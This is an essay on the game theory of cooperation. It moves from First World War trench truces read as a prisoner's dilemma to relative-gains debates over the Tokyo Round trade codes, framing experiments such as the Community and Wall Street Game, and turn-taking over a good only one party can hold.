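The first months of the war were mobile and very bloody. According to Axelrod, once the lines had settled, restraint emerged in many places without anyone arranging it. The earliest cases may have involved meals. Both sides sent men back for rations after dark, and in November 1914 a British sergeant or corporal noticed that his ration parties had become careless enough to laugh and talk on the way back. Heavy rain could also make serious attacks almost impossible, and the quiet sometimes lasted after the weather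 improved. At Christmas, soldiers from both sides met between the lines. Crocker (2016) argues in *The Christmas Truce*, using sources from the time, that this resulted from static trench conditions and the soldiers' professionalism rather than defiance.

Some units agreed on terms by shouting or signalling. In one sector, snipers on both sides left the hour from 8 to 9 a.m. free for "private business" and did not shoot at certain places marked with a flag. Headquarters stopped most open agreements by court-martialling several soldiers and punishing whole battalions.

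Soldiers then turned to arrangements that senior officers could not easily detect. They kept firing but took care to do no harm. One British gun fired at the same spot at seven every evening, and curious Germans crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. Elsewhere, a British colonel worked out the German shelling timetable within a day or two and timed his walks around it, which visiting staff officers thought very risky. *Why Blackadder Goes Forth could have been a lot funnier*, a 2013 essay based partly on a 1968 paper by Ashworth, describes trenches less than ten yards apart where French soldiers, ordered to throw bombs during the night, agreed with the Germans opposite to throw them to the left and right of the trench. Staff officers heard the expected amount of noise, while the enemy could tell from its regularity that nobody meant any harm.

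Each side also made sure the other didn't mistake restraint for weakness. German snipers would fire at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and artillery crews sometimes placed a few accurate shots to show what they could do.

### Punishment and handover

A British soldier explained in 1916 that his side could easily have shelled the crowded supply road behind the German trenches but did not, because the Germans would have cut off British rations in return: "if you prevent your enemy from drawing his rations, his remedy is simple". Units often punished a breach more heavily than tit for tat would. One British officer wrote that his men never used rifle grenades unless the Germans became particularly noisy, because the Germans fired back three for every one. Units could also retaliate with a different weapon. When German mortars hit one British line during an uncertain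 period, the British answered with both mortars and rifle grenades.

Three-for-one retaliation usually died out, even though one-for-one retaliation can go on indefinitely after a mistake. Axelrod suggested two reasons: the side that started the trouble could accept the heavier reply without firing back, and many shots missed. Suppose each unit fires three shots for every one that does it harm. If one shot in five does harm, each reply causes on average 0.6 times as much harm as the attack that provoked it and the exchange soon fades, but if more than one in three does harm, the exchange grows.

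Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, objects that occasional attacks followed by controlled retaliation do not fit an equilibrium in which both sides play tit for tat. This objection holds only if nobody makes mistakes, and trench warfare had many accidents and impulsive soldiers. The severity of the retaliation is harder to reconcile with Axelrod's 1984 advice to respond with slightly less than the provocation.

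About every eight days, a battalion changed places with another resting behind it. This could have given each battalion a known last round, when it could fire freely and leave its successor to face the retaliation. The men going out prevented this by explaining the local understanding to the men coming in. One experienced soldier told a newcomer that "Mr. Bosche" was not a bad fellow and would leave him alone if he did the same. The truce on a stretch of trench could therefore outlast any one battalion's stay.

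Gunners were a constant difficulty for the truces because the enemy infantry could hardly reach them. British and German infantrymen tried to keep their own artillery quiet, and a German gunner recalled gifts of food. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) describes a subtler method from Ashworth's book. When enemy guns shelled a trench, its occupants asked their own gunners to shell the enemy infantry, who would then press the enemy gunners to stop. This worked better than firing at the enemy guns.

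Ashworth estimated that truces existed about a quarter of the time. In his 1968 paper, he studied two British battalions between June 1915 and January 1918. Outside major offensives, he classed 35 to 50 per cent of their sectors as quiet and 20 to 25 per cent as active, and could not classify the rest. Two battalions are a small sample, and a sector could be quiet for other reasons, so the estimate of a quarter is safer. Truces occurred overwhelmingly between ordinary units. Elite units had different attitudes and incentives. Northcott and Alexandrova argue that this difference is a large part of the explanation and that a single set of payoffs omits it.

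### The soldiers' payoffs and the generals'

Axelrod treated the opposing battalions as players in a prisoner's dilemma. A battalion had about a thousand men, large enough to be responsible for a stretch of front but small enough for its officers to control. It could shoot to kill or deliberately shoot to avoid causing damage. Axelrod reasoned that shooting to kill was better in the short run whatever the other side did, because weakening the enemy would help a battalion survive if its generals later ordered a major battle there. But both sides preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing, which brought heavy losses for little or no relative gain.

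The Allied high command ranked the outcomes differently. Its strategy was attrition, and it counted equal losses as progress because it believed Germany would run out of men first.

| Outcome | Battalion, according to Axelrod | Allied high command |
|---|---|---|
| Only the enemy holds back | best | best |
| Both hold back | second | third |
| Both shoot to kill | third | second |
| Only one's own side holds back | worst | worst |

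The British, French and German high commands all opposed the truces. They feared for their men's morale, and each believed that constant attack was the only way to win. Axelrod thought that, for the high commands, the war was close to zero-sum. If so, any truce that helped one side must have hurt the other, and one side's command should have welcomed it, so the commands cannot all have been right about who gained from the fighting.

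Two quantities describe the battalions' position. Let g be what a battalion gains by shooting to kill instead of shooting to miss, after allowing for any extra risk to itself. Let d be the damage it suffers when the other side shoots to kill. If mutual restraint counts as 0, then T = g, R = 0, P = g − d and S = −d. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when g is positive but smaller than d, and the threshold for cooperation is g/d. Gunners had little to fear from return fire, so their d was small and their threshold high. The infantry's gifts partly made up for that difference.

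Friendly contact could also change the payoffs. After a German salvo interrupted a peaceful morning, a Saxon soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise to the British and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod thought the apology showed real regret, not only a wish to avoid retaliation. A soldier who would regret hurting the men opposite has a smaller g, so he is less tempted to attack them.

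### Raids

Between battles, generals had trouble checking whether their men were trying to hit the enemy. One British unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no-man's-land. Raids were much harder to fake, because they produced prisoners if they succeeded and casualties if they failed. In a raid, ten to two hundred men entered the enemy's trenches with orders to kill or capture whoever they found.

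The British command adopted raiding to show the French that it was doing its share, not to end the truces. It also expected raids to raise morale and kill more Germans than British. By about August or September 1916, *General Sir Douglas Haig's Trench Raid Map* gave details of 225 Allied and German raids between Ypres and the Somme.

Raids removed most of what had limited retaliation. The raided side could not tell whether more attacks would follow, and the raiders knew a reply would come but not when or where. Headquarters could now order a reply and set its size, so the men in the trenches could no longer let the matter drop. Many also felt they owed revenge to dead comrades, which raised g just as friendly contact had lowered it. The Canadian War Museum notes that many officers thought raids kept troops alert and aggressive, while ordinary soldiers often found them terrifying and pointless.

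Soldiers understood that raids threatened the truces. Ashworth found a short story by a soldier in which the British, ordered to raid for a prisoner or a corpse, visit the Germans and offer money and a stray German dog in exchange for a volunteer. The Germans refuse, but they hand over a man who has just died, on condition that the British bury him decently. Headquarters gets its body and the truce survives. In practice, neither side had prisoners or bodies to trade.

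The timing supports Axelrod's explanation, but only for part of the front. Northcott and Alexandrova point out that most sectors had no truce even before raiding increased. Some truces ended because of tunnelling under enemy trenches or friction between front-line soldiers and other troops in the same army.

### Did the soldiers need reciprocity?

In *Methodology as ideology* (2008), Gelman rejects the payoffs in Axelrod's account. A soldier who fires reveals his position and may be shot, so holding fire immediately reduces his own risk. If that risk outweighs the gain from firing, he does best to hold fire whatever the enemy does, and even two battalions that met for a single afternoon would leave each other alone. Cooperation would then be "completely natural" and require "no special explanation", as Gelman writes in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the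 Western Front* (2005). Gelman thinks the fighting needs explaining instead, and argues that commanders manipulated the situation to make soldiers fight. The political scientist Joanne Gowa had made a similar criticism in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book.

Axelrod's own account also supports this objection. The benefit he described depended on a major battle in the same sector, and replacements usually kept a damaged unit going until then. A rifleman who fired would take the risk himself but share that benefit with a thousand others. In 2010, a reader of Gelman's blog suggested that in a one-shot game a soldier could shoot and go home to fame and money. The reply was that the soldier would still have no individual incentive to risk his life.

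Gelman also stresses that commanders had to push soldiers into fighting, but this fits both accounts. Men who expect heavy retaliation will resist orders to attack even if a single unanswered attack would benefit them. A better test would be how a unit behaved when it could attack without fear of retaliation, such as when it was about to leave its sector for good with no successor to protect.

Axelrod did not address Gelman's point when he answered his critics in the 2023 memoir. He says there that he had meant the trenches as an illustration and hadn't expected them to convince anybody. But he could reply that the choice he described was between shooting to kill and shooting to miss, and that a soldier gives away his position either way. Most of the risk Gelman describes therefore drops out of g. The remaining gain may be tiny, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is positive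 and smaller than d, and a tiny gain makes the threshold very low. Commanders could also supply the gain by rewarding aggression and punishing idleness. Ritual firing weakened that incentive wherever commanders couldn't tell a deliberate miss from a genuine one.

The soldiers' explanations favour Axelrod more clearly. They said they didn't shell the enemy's ration road or fire their rifle grenades because the enemy would retaliate in kind or worse. Northcott and Alexandrova, who reject the prisoner's dilemma as an explanation of the truces, say that Ashworth and the soldiers both found the logic of reciprocity too obvious to need much discussion. If nobody had gained by attacking, the soldiers would have had little reason to demonstrate their marksmanship or retaliate three for one.

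Perhaps Gelman is right about most riflemen, and Axelrod is right about the people the riflemen could not fully control. Gelman says he has no special knowledge of the war and relies on the same book as Axelrod, so they disagree about how to read Ashworth's evidence. One soldier quoted in Ashworth's 1968 paper called the trench mortar officer the most unpopular man in the trenches. He wrote that it was unwise to fire a mortar too often from the same place, which supports Gelman's point about exposure. But the men objected to the officer firing it from anywhere, presumably because the German reply would land on them.

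## Zero-sum framing, from the Tokyo Round trade codes to the Wall Street Game

The Allied high command and its battalions in the trenches fought for the same ground but valued the enemy's losses differently.

People treat a situation as zero-sum for two reasons. Some want the other side to have less than they do. Others don't care how the other side does, but believe its gains must come out of their own share. If that belief is false, better information can lead them to cooperate, but it won't change the minds of people who want a lead.

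### Caring about the lead

Suppose each party values an outcome at its own payoff minus k times the other's. (Here k is the weight on the rival's payoff, not the cost of contesting an item.) If X defects alone, X gets T and Y gets S, so X values the outcome at T − kS. X values mutual cooperation at R − kR and mutual defection at P − kP. With these values, the grim trigger sustains cooperation if

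δ ≥ [T − R + k(R − S)] / [T − P + k(P − S)].

With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, the values change as follows:

| k | Defecting alone | Mutual cooperation | Mutual defection | Cooperating alone | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −3.75 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 1 |

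At k = 1, the two parties' values add up to zero in every outcome. Defection is then rational however long the game lasts, because repeating a zero-sum game gives them nothing to trade. The same is true of any prisoner's dilemma at k = 1, because the fraction's numerator and denominator are equal whatever the four payoffs are. When k is above 1, a party prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, as the Allied high command did.

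The two-item game shows why the threshold climbs so fast. When X concedes item 2, X loses 0.5 and Y gains 2. At k = 0.5, Y's gain lowers X's payoff by another 1, for a total loss of 1.5. A concession from Y is worth 2 to X, plus 0.25 for Y's loss. The threshold is therefore 1.5/2.25, or two-thirds, instead of a quarter. A large gain from trade gives X a reason to cooperate if X ignores Y's payoff, but it also increases X's loss from each concession if X resents Y's share.

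The formula also covers goodwill. At k = −0.25, X values each unit that Y gains as much as a quarter of a unit of its own gain, and the threshold in the two-item game falls to zero. X would then be willing to concede item 2 even to someone it will never meet again.

One envious party is enough to prevent equal cooperation. If X has k = 1 and Y has k = 0, X will not give up any lead for an equal split, and Y has no reason to keep conceding. But Y can get X to cooperate by accepting a smaller share. Under the unequal schedule described earlier, in which X claims both items in every other round, X has an average lead of 1.25, and Y still gets 0.5 more than it could by fighting. Both can keep to this schedule if δ is at least about 0.64. If Y also has k = 1, no such bargain exists, because they cannot both be ahead.

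### Grieco and the Tokyo Round codes

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, scholars of international relations argued about relative gains, a state's gains measured against its rival's. Liberal institutionalists drew on Axelrod and held that reciprocity and international institutions could sustain cooperation without a world government. Realists thought this too hopeful. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) argued that the institutionalists had misunderstood why the lack of a world government makes states reluctant to cooperate. Lieshout (1992), replying to Grieco in *Neo-institutional realism*, thought the article must have become one of the field's most cited in recent years.

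The institutionalists worried mainly about cheating. Grieco (1990), in *Cooperation among Nations*, added that a state may refuse an agreement that everyone would keep, because its partner would gain more and might later use that advantage against it. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they want above all to avoid falling behind.

Grieco wrote a state's utility as V − s(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's and s is its sensitivity to the gap. Dividing by 1 + s doesn't affect any choice and gives the state's own payoff minus k times its partner's, with k = s/(1 + s). When s is 1, k is 0.5 and the discount factor must be at least 0.78. Because k stays below 1 however large s becomes, Grieco's states can always sustain an equal bargain if they are patient enough, although the minimum discount factor rises to about 0.96 when s is 9.

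Unequal bargains are much more fragile. Suppose an agreement gives one state 4 and the other 2, while failure gives each 1. The second state would double its payoff by agreeing. But at s = 0.5 it values the agreement at 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as failure, and at any higher s it refuses. More patience doesn't help, because the state then prefers failure to the agreement itself.

Grieco's evidence came from the Tokyo Round, world trade negotiations that ended in 1979. Earlier rounds had mostly cut tariffs. This one also produced codes of conduct on non-tariff barriers, such as product standards and customs procedures, which governments had considered domestic matters. According to a World Bank summary, one code aimed to stop countries from using technical regulations and standards to impede trade. Another replaced various methods of valuing imports at customs with a uniform system, and a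 third revised the rules against dumping, which is selling abroad at unfairly low prices.

Grieco asked why the United States and the European Community cooperated better under some Tokyo Round codes than under others. The lack of a world government was common to all the codes, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. He thought fear of unequal gains explained it better than fear of cheating. The case was a hard test for realism, because most of the Community's members were military allies of the United States and had little reason to fear that it would use its trade gains to attack them.

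However, a government may resist a code either because it fears that its partner will get ahead or because it wants to protect a domestic manufacturer that would lose business and has allies in parliament. Both motives would make it resist the codes that opened its markets furthest. Milner (1992), in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, reviewed Grieco's book with other work on cooperation and criticised this literature for neglecting domestic politics. Evidence that officials turned down a code that would have helped their own industries, because it would have helped foreign ones more, would favour Grieco. If they turned it down because it would have hurt their own industries, that fits a government with a k of zero.

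Cheating is also easier to deter when the other side can see it. In *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, Lipson (1984) thought that a major accomplishment of the Tokyo Round was making non-tariff barriers more visible to foreign producers. If some barriers remained easier to hide than others, cooperation could vary from code to code even if governments were not concerned about relative gains.

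Linkage offers a way around unequal gains, however much they mattered in this case. Suppose one code is worth 4 to the United States and 2 to the Community, a second is worth 2 to the United States and 4 to the Community, and each side gets 1 from any code that fails. If both have s = 1, the Community subtracts the gap of 2 from its own gain of 2, which leaves 0, so it refuses the first code. The United States refuses the second for the same reason. As a package, the codes give each side 6 with no gap, which is more than the 2 each would get if both codes failed.

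Governments are not always well organised to make such packages. Lipson observed that separate bureaucracies tend to manage a country's part in separate agreements. He thought this strengthens the ties between successive rounds on a single issue but weakens the ties across issues. A standards office that looks only at its own code will see a gap that the government as a whole might accept. Lipson also gave an example of compensation across countries, in which the United States "bought" Japan's entry into the world trade agreement with trade concessions to several European states.

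### Snidal's and Powell's replies

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but showed that the effect shrinks as the number of competitors grows. This is because a state gains relative to everyone outside the bargain, even if its partner gains just as much.

A simple way to extend the earlier formula to several rivals is to assume that X cares about its payoff minus the average payoff of its rivals. With one rival, k = 1 and cooperation is impossible. With two, a one-unit gain by Y raises the average by only half a unit, so X treats its dispute with Y as if k were 0.5, and the threshold under the tournament payoffs falls to 0.78. It is about 0.65 with four rivals and 0.56 with ten, not far above the 0.5 for parties with no interest in each other's payoffs.

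This result requires X to care about all its rivals equally. If X cares mostly about Y, Y's gains keep most of their weight. Snidal allowed that relative gains might affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are the most important. The United States and the Community were two of the world's largest traders, so his argument is weaker for the Tokyo Round codes than for an agreement among many countries of similar size.

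He also found that relative gains matter much less if the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Neither side is then tempted to defect on a cooperating partner unless k exceeds 0.25. The threshold is only 0.4 at k = 0.5, though it still reaches 1 at k = 1.

Robert Powell objected to the idea that states differ in their taste for relative gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), an essay on the debate, recounts how his 1991 article borrowed a comparison from economics. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both maximise profit, and they explain the firms' different behaviour by their circumstances. Powell proposed treating states the same way. In his model, states care only about their own payoffs,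 but one may be able to use today's gains to attack the other later. Cooperation collapses if a state would gain more by attacking than it would lose by fighting, and becomes possible again if the losses would be too great. In *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994), Powell argued that the two camps had mistaken an effect for a cause. How much a state worries about relative gains depends on how dangerous its surroundings are, so the worry needs explaining.

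Powell's point can be put in terms of Grieco's s. If a state thinks there is a probability q of a later conflict in which each unit of today's lead will be worth v, it should add qv for every unit by which it leads and subtract qv for every unit by which it trails. This is Grieco's utility with s = qv. If v is 5 and the chance of conflict is 2 per cent, s is 0.1 and the threshold with the tournament payoffs is 0.56. If the chance of conflict is 50 per cent and the state's tastes are unchanged, s is 2.5 and the threshold is 0.88.

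This makes the theory easier to test, because anyone can look for signs of q and v. Two hostile neighbours should worry about a gap that two allies ignore. If allies also worry, they may expect a different kind of later contest, perhaps one in which a larger market share now helps a firm dominate the market later. But if winning one contest makes the winner stronger in the next, the players are no longer repeating the same game, and this substitution captures only part of the problem.

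### Where the dispute stands

The 2025 essay calls the whole debate "rather silly and out of focus". Its main criticism, which is also Powell's, is that the two camps were arguing about which preferences to assume, a question that observing states' conduct could not settle. It is equally critical of the institutionalists' 1995 reply, in which Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin argued that institutions help states by providing information and making commitments more credible. It objects that a realist could say the same, and that neither side explained in enough detail when commitments fail.

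The essay goes further than Powell, arguing that any good important enough to fight over can be divided and that dividing it is zero-sum, so all gains are relative. When China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border in 1993, China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. Any goodwill that followed was a "dividend" and did not change the division.

A kilometre of border that goes to China does not go to India, but the game is not zero-sum, because an agreement can also save both countries the cost of fighting over the land. As in the two-item example with equal tastes, that saving can make cooperation worthwhile even though the goods add up to a fixed total. A party deciding whether to fight has the same incentive whether the saving is counted as part of the gain or as a dividend.

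The essay also argues that a simple repeated prisoner's dilemma gives institutionalists no answer to the realists, but the threshold formula gives them a partial one. In the essay's example, the payoffs are 0 for defecting alone, −1 for mutual cooperation, −5 for mutual defection and −10 for cooperating alone, so the threshold is 0.2 at k = 0 and 0.73 at k = 0.5. Relative gains make cooperation much harder, but they rule it out only when a party cares about its rival's payoff as much as its own.

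Researchers have since looked for such preferences in the public. In 2017, Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim reported a survey experiment that varied who would gain or lose from a trade policy. Americans who saw a great deal of competition between countries preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its trading partner to one that helped both. They chose as if k were positive, even though the policy description stated that both countries could gain. Governments that depend on such voters might refuse mutually beneficial agreements for reasons that neither Grieco nor Powell considered.

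### One game under two names

Experimenters can hold the payoffs fixed and change only how people think about the game. In a study published in 2004, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had pairs of people play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with identical rules and payoffs. They told some players that it was the Community Game and others that it was the Wall Street Game.

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), a review of such experiments, reports that among 48 players, cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name. Liberman and colleagues also asked people who knew the players to predict their choices. These people greatly underestimated the effect of the name, and a player's reputation as cooperative or uncooperative did not predict that player's choices. A second experiment in the study, with Israeli pilots, found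 an effect in the same direction.

A player who cared only about money should have defected under either name, since everyone knew the game would last seven rounds. So should a player who cared only about winning. The name must have influenced players who were willing to cooperate under some conditions.

The effect is famous, but its size is less certain, because with about 24 players under each name, chance alone could move the difference by ten points or more. The review lists later experiments with similar pairs of names, including those by Jordi Brandts and Christiane Schwieren, by Thomas de Haan and Roel van Veldhuizen, by Simon Columbus and colleagues, and by Ellingsen and colleagues. Brandts and Schwieren used a public goods game, in which several players decide how much to pay into a common fund.

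| Experiment | Game | Players | Name compared with "Community" | Difference in favour of "Community" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues (2004) | prisoner's dilemma, 7 rounds | 48 | Wall Street | +34.6 points |
| Brandts and Schwieren (2009) | public goods, 1 round | 93 | Stock Exchange | −0.5 |
| Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) | prisoner's dilemma, 1 round | 448 | Stock Market | +18.5 |
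| De Haan and van Veldhuizen (2015) | prisoner's dilemma, 1 round | 52 | Banker | −8.9 |
| Columbus and colleagues (2020) | prisoner's dilemma, 1 round | 204 | Stock Exchange | +10.7 |

The largest of these experiments found about half the original effect, which is still substantial. No study in the review that compared a special name with a neutral one found a clearly significant difference, so it is hard to say whether "Community" encourages cooperation or "Wall Street" discourages it. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* cites a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more when they thought the game represented international negotiations than when they thought it represented economic bargaining, though trade diplomats could reasonably describe their work as either.

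### Do names change preferences or expectations?

A game's name could lower k by making people care more about each other. It could also change what they expect from the other player without changing their preferences. Expectations don't affect a selfish player's choice in a single prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. But they matter to someone who is willing to cooperate if the other player does.

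Suppose such a player feels bad enough about betraying a cooperator to value that outcome at 2 instead of 5, and the other tournament payoffs are unchanged. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above one half. When two such players meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, because neither player would do better by switching alone. A name for the game that raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 for both players therefore moves them from defecting to cooperating, even though they value the outcomes as before.

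In *Social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) tested whether the name of a game changes players' preferences or their expectations of each other. When both players moved at once, the Community name produced more cooperation than the Stock Market name. The difference vanished when only one player controlled her own move, or when the players moved in turn. The second player already knows what the first has done and needs no expectations, so if the name changed preferences, it should still have affected her choice. The first player has to guess how the second will respond, but if the name doesn't change second players' responses, she has no reason to expect that it will.

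Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) ran a similar test in *Do People Care about Social Context*, using dictator games. In these games one person divides money and the other has no say, so expectations can have little effect. According to the 2023 review, changing the game's name had no effect on how people divided the money, which again suggests that names change expectations rather than preferences.

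Later experiments complicate this account. The 2023 study included its own experiment with 188 people at ETH Zürich, who played in groups of four. The game was called Community, Wall Street or Environment, or had no special name. Each player had 20 points and could put any number into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each point contributed therefore returned 0.4 to the contributor and 1.6 to the group. The name made no difference to contributions in a single round. Over ten rounds with changing groups, people contributed more under the Community name than under the Wall Street name, where contributions fell steeply.

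The experimenters had measured the players' preferences beforehand, on a scale from competitive people, who want the largest possible lead, to altruists, who want the other person to have as much as possible. These preferences were most strongly related to contributions under the Community name. Under the Wall Street name, players seemed to disregard them. A game's name may therefore affect whether people act on their preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

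Two versions of a study of leadership reached opposite conclusions. The working paper, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), found that people contributed more under the Wall Street name, but that the difference disappeared after controlling for what players expected of each other. The published version, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024), reported two studies and found that contributions were lowest when the game had the Community name and the players were called first and second movers instead of leaders and followers. These effects remained after controlling for expectations. Perhaps people hold a leader in a "community" to a higher standard, or perhaps the measures of expectations missed something. Ellingsen and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because they removed the need for expectations instead of adjusting for them statistically.

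Beliefs about others' preferences can matter as much as the preferences themselves. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player knows their own altruism but can only guess at the other's. Two equally altruistic groups can then cooperate at different rates if the members of one are less sure of each other's altruism. A game's wording may also affect punishment. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* found that moral wording made people more willing both to cooperate and to pay to punish.

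### Overlooking a joint gain

The players in the Wall Street Game could see from the payoffs that they would both do better if both cooperated than if both defected. If they expected each other to defect, that was a judgement about people. Negotiators often make a different mistake because they don't know what the other side wants.

In 1990, Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie studied negotiations over several issues at once, some of which mattered more to one side than to the other. Most negotiators began by assuming that the other side's interests were directly opposed to their own, which psychologists call the fixed-pie error. Those who discovered early that this assumption was wrong earned more, because they could give way on an issue that mattered little to them in return for one that mattered a lot.

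The same error is easy to make in the two-item game. X values item 1 at 4 and item 2 at 1. Y values item 2 at 4, but X assumes that Y's values match its own, so X believes the items are worth 5 in total however they are divided. X expects Y to refuse item 2 alone, because X thinks Y would get 1 instead of the 2.5 it could average by fighting. X therefore claims both items, as does Y, and they get 2.5 each, although Y would have accepted item 2 alone.

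Later rounds may not correct the mistake. Y claims both items, as X expected of somebody who wants the same things. If Y has made the same assumption about X, each round of conflict will seem to both of them to confirm it, and each of them will keep losing 1.5 a round.

People also overlook joint gains when they have nothing at stake themselves. In experiments that Samuel Johnson, Jiewen Zhang and Frank Keil published in 2022, participants read about ordinary purchases and swaps and judged whether each party ended up better off. Many denied that both sides had gained, even though the trades were voluntary. Participants were especially likely to think the buyer had not benefited. One reason was that they treated money as wealth and overlooked the value of what it bought. Another was that they forgot the buyer must have had a reason to buy.

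Zero-sum beliefs can also come from experience. Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed 20,400 residents of the United States for a 2023 study. Zero-sum thinking was less common among people whose families had moved up economically, and more common among those whose ancestors had been enslaved. People who thought this way were more likely to support redistribution and affirmative action, but also stricter limits on immigration, so the belief is not confined to one political party. Slaveholders did gain at the expense of the people they enslaved, so someone who learned about economic life from a family with that history may have drawn a sound conclusion from the evidence, even if it is a poor guide to a particular trade today.

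### When defecting is a mistake

X may claim both items for any of these reasons. The reasons require different remedies, but an observer who sees only the claim cannot tell which one applies.

| Why X claims both items | Is X mistaken? | What would lead X to concede |
|---|---|---|
| X values Y's loss as much as its own gain | no, however long the future | only a bargain that puts X ahead |
| X's discount factor is below the threshold | no | more frequent dealings, or more to lose later |
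| X expects Y to claim both whatever X does, and is right | no | a change in Y's conduct |
| X expects the same, but Y would return a concession | yes, about Y's conduct | evidence that Y reciprocates |
| X believes that Y wants the same item most, but Y does not | yes, about the payoffs | learning what Y wants |

The third and fourth rows are more alike than they look. If X and Y would each cooperate with a cooperator but each expects the other to defect, both will defect and both predictions will come true. Yet each has misjudged what the other would do if treated differently, and neither can discover the mistake while the conflict continues.

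The argument about the Tokyo Round has the same difficulty, because the recorded votes and delays are consistent with two explanations. The Community may have resisted a code because a larger American gain would have weakened European firms in later competition, in which case it responded correctly to its payoffs. Or it may have made the fixed-pie error of assuming that whatever pleased American exporters must be bad for Europe.

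A party that doesn't know which kind of opponent it faces can try a concession. If X gives up item 2 for one round while Y still claims both, X loses 0.5. If Y responds by cooperating from then on, X gains 1.5 in every later round. At δ = 0.9 those later gains are worth 13.5, so the concession is worthwhile if X thinks there is more than one chance in 27 that Y will cooperate. At δ = 0.5 the threshold is one in three. If Y wants only to be ahead, it will take the item and keep claiming both, and X can return to doing the same.

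## Taking turns with a good only one can hold

A party gives up more by trying out a concession when there is only one item, because it gets nothing that round. Suppose X and Y want the same parking space every day, and a day's use is worth 1 to either of them. If both claim it, each has an even chance of getting it and can expect v, which is one half minus the loss from quarrelling. If quarrelling causes any loss, v is below one half. If neither claims the space, both get nothing.

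In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides can cooperate at once, but when only one side can hold the good, it goes to waste if both concede. One side has to concede while the other claims the good, and the side that claims it can repay the concession only by conceding later.

### How patient turn-takers must be

Suppose X and Y alternate, and today is Y's turn. If X stands aside and they keep to the arrangement, X gets 0 today, 1 tomorrow, 0 the day after and so on. The discounted sum δ + δ³ + δ⁵ + … comes to δ/(1 − δ²). If X claims the space today and Y responds by claiming it every day from then on, X gets v every day, which is worth v/(1 − δ). X therefore waits its turn if

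δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ v/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ v/(1 − v).

Y has nothing to gain by deviating today, since 1 is the most anyone can get from a day.

If a quarrel leaves each side with v = 0.25, the threshold is 1/3. If v is 0.4, the threshold is 2/3. If neither side loses anything by fighting, v is 0.5 and the threshold is 1, because taking turns then gives neither side more than fighting does. The threshold was also 1 for two items that both parties valued equally.

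Short turns need less patience than long ones. If each turn lasts m days, the condition becomes δᵐ ≥ v/(1 − v). At v = 0.25, a party needs a δ of at least 1/3 to sit out one day and at least about 0.80 to sit out five.

The order matters a little too. At δ = 0.9, the party with the first turn gets 5.3 in total and the other gets 4.7. Both totals are higher than the 4 each would get from fighting at v = 0.4. The parties can toss a coin to decide who starts.

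Equal turns may not suit a party that usually wins. If a quarrel is worth 0.6 a day to X and 0.2 to Y, X will refuse to alternate, because that would give it only half the days. Two days in three for X and one for Y would be better for both, provided they are patient. (This assumes that winning today does not make X stronger tomorrow.)

### Fixed turns or greater need

Under a fixed rota, the good may go to the person who wants it less that day. In *Which Way to Cooperate*, Kaplan and Ruffle (2011) designed a game in which people could either take turns or decide by how much each wanted the good. They paired students at Ben-Gurion University for 80 rounds. In each round, both players privately drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to enter or stay out. A player who entered alone earned their number. If both entered, each earned a third of their number. Staying out earned nothing,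 so a player always earned more in a single round by entering.

Two players who always entered could expect 2 points a round between them. If they alternated, they could expect 3. If each entered only on a 3, 4 or 5, they could expect 2.88. This "cutoff" rule resembles conceding the less valued of two items, except that sometimes both players enter and sometimes neither does. If the players had seen each other's numbers before choosing, the one with the higher number could have entered every time, for an average of 3.8.

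In one version, 62 players saw their partner's number after each round. In another, 62 different players never saw it. Kaplan and Ruffle then ran both versions again with new players and added 100 to every number. They classified each player by the rule that best fitted their choices in rounds 11 to 70:

| Rule | 1 to 5, shown | 1 to 5, hidden | 101 to 105, shown | 101 to 105, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
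| Always enter | 14% | 20% | 23% | 31% |
| Stay out on low numbers | 83% | 72% | 3% | 6% |
| Alternate | 3% | 8% | 73% | 64% |

With the small numbers, hardly anybody took turns, even though doing so earned slightly more. A player who stays out on a 1 gives up little, and can start doing it without waiting for the partner to understand. Taking turns requires both players to coordinate, and several who tried it gave up when their partner did not follow. With the large numbers, a low draw was worth nearly as much as a high one, so there was little point in basing the decision to enter on the number drawn.

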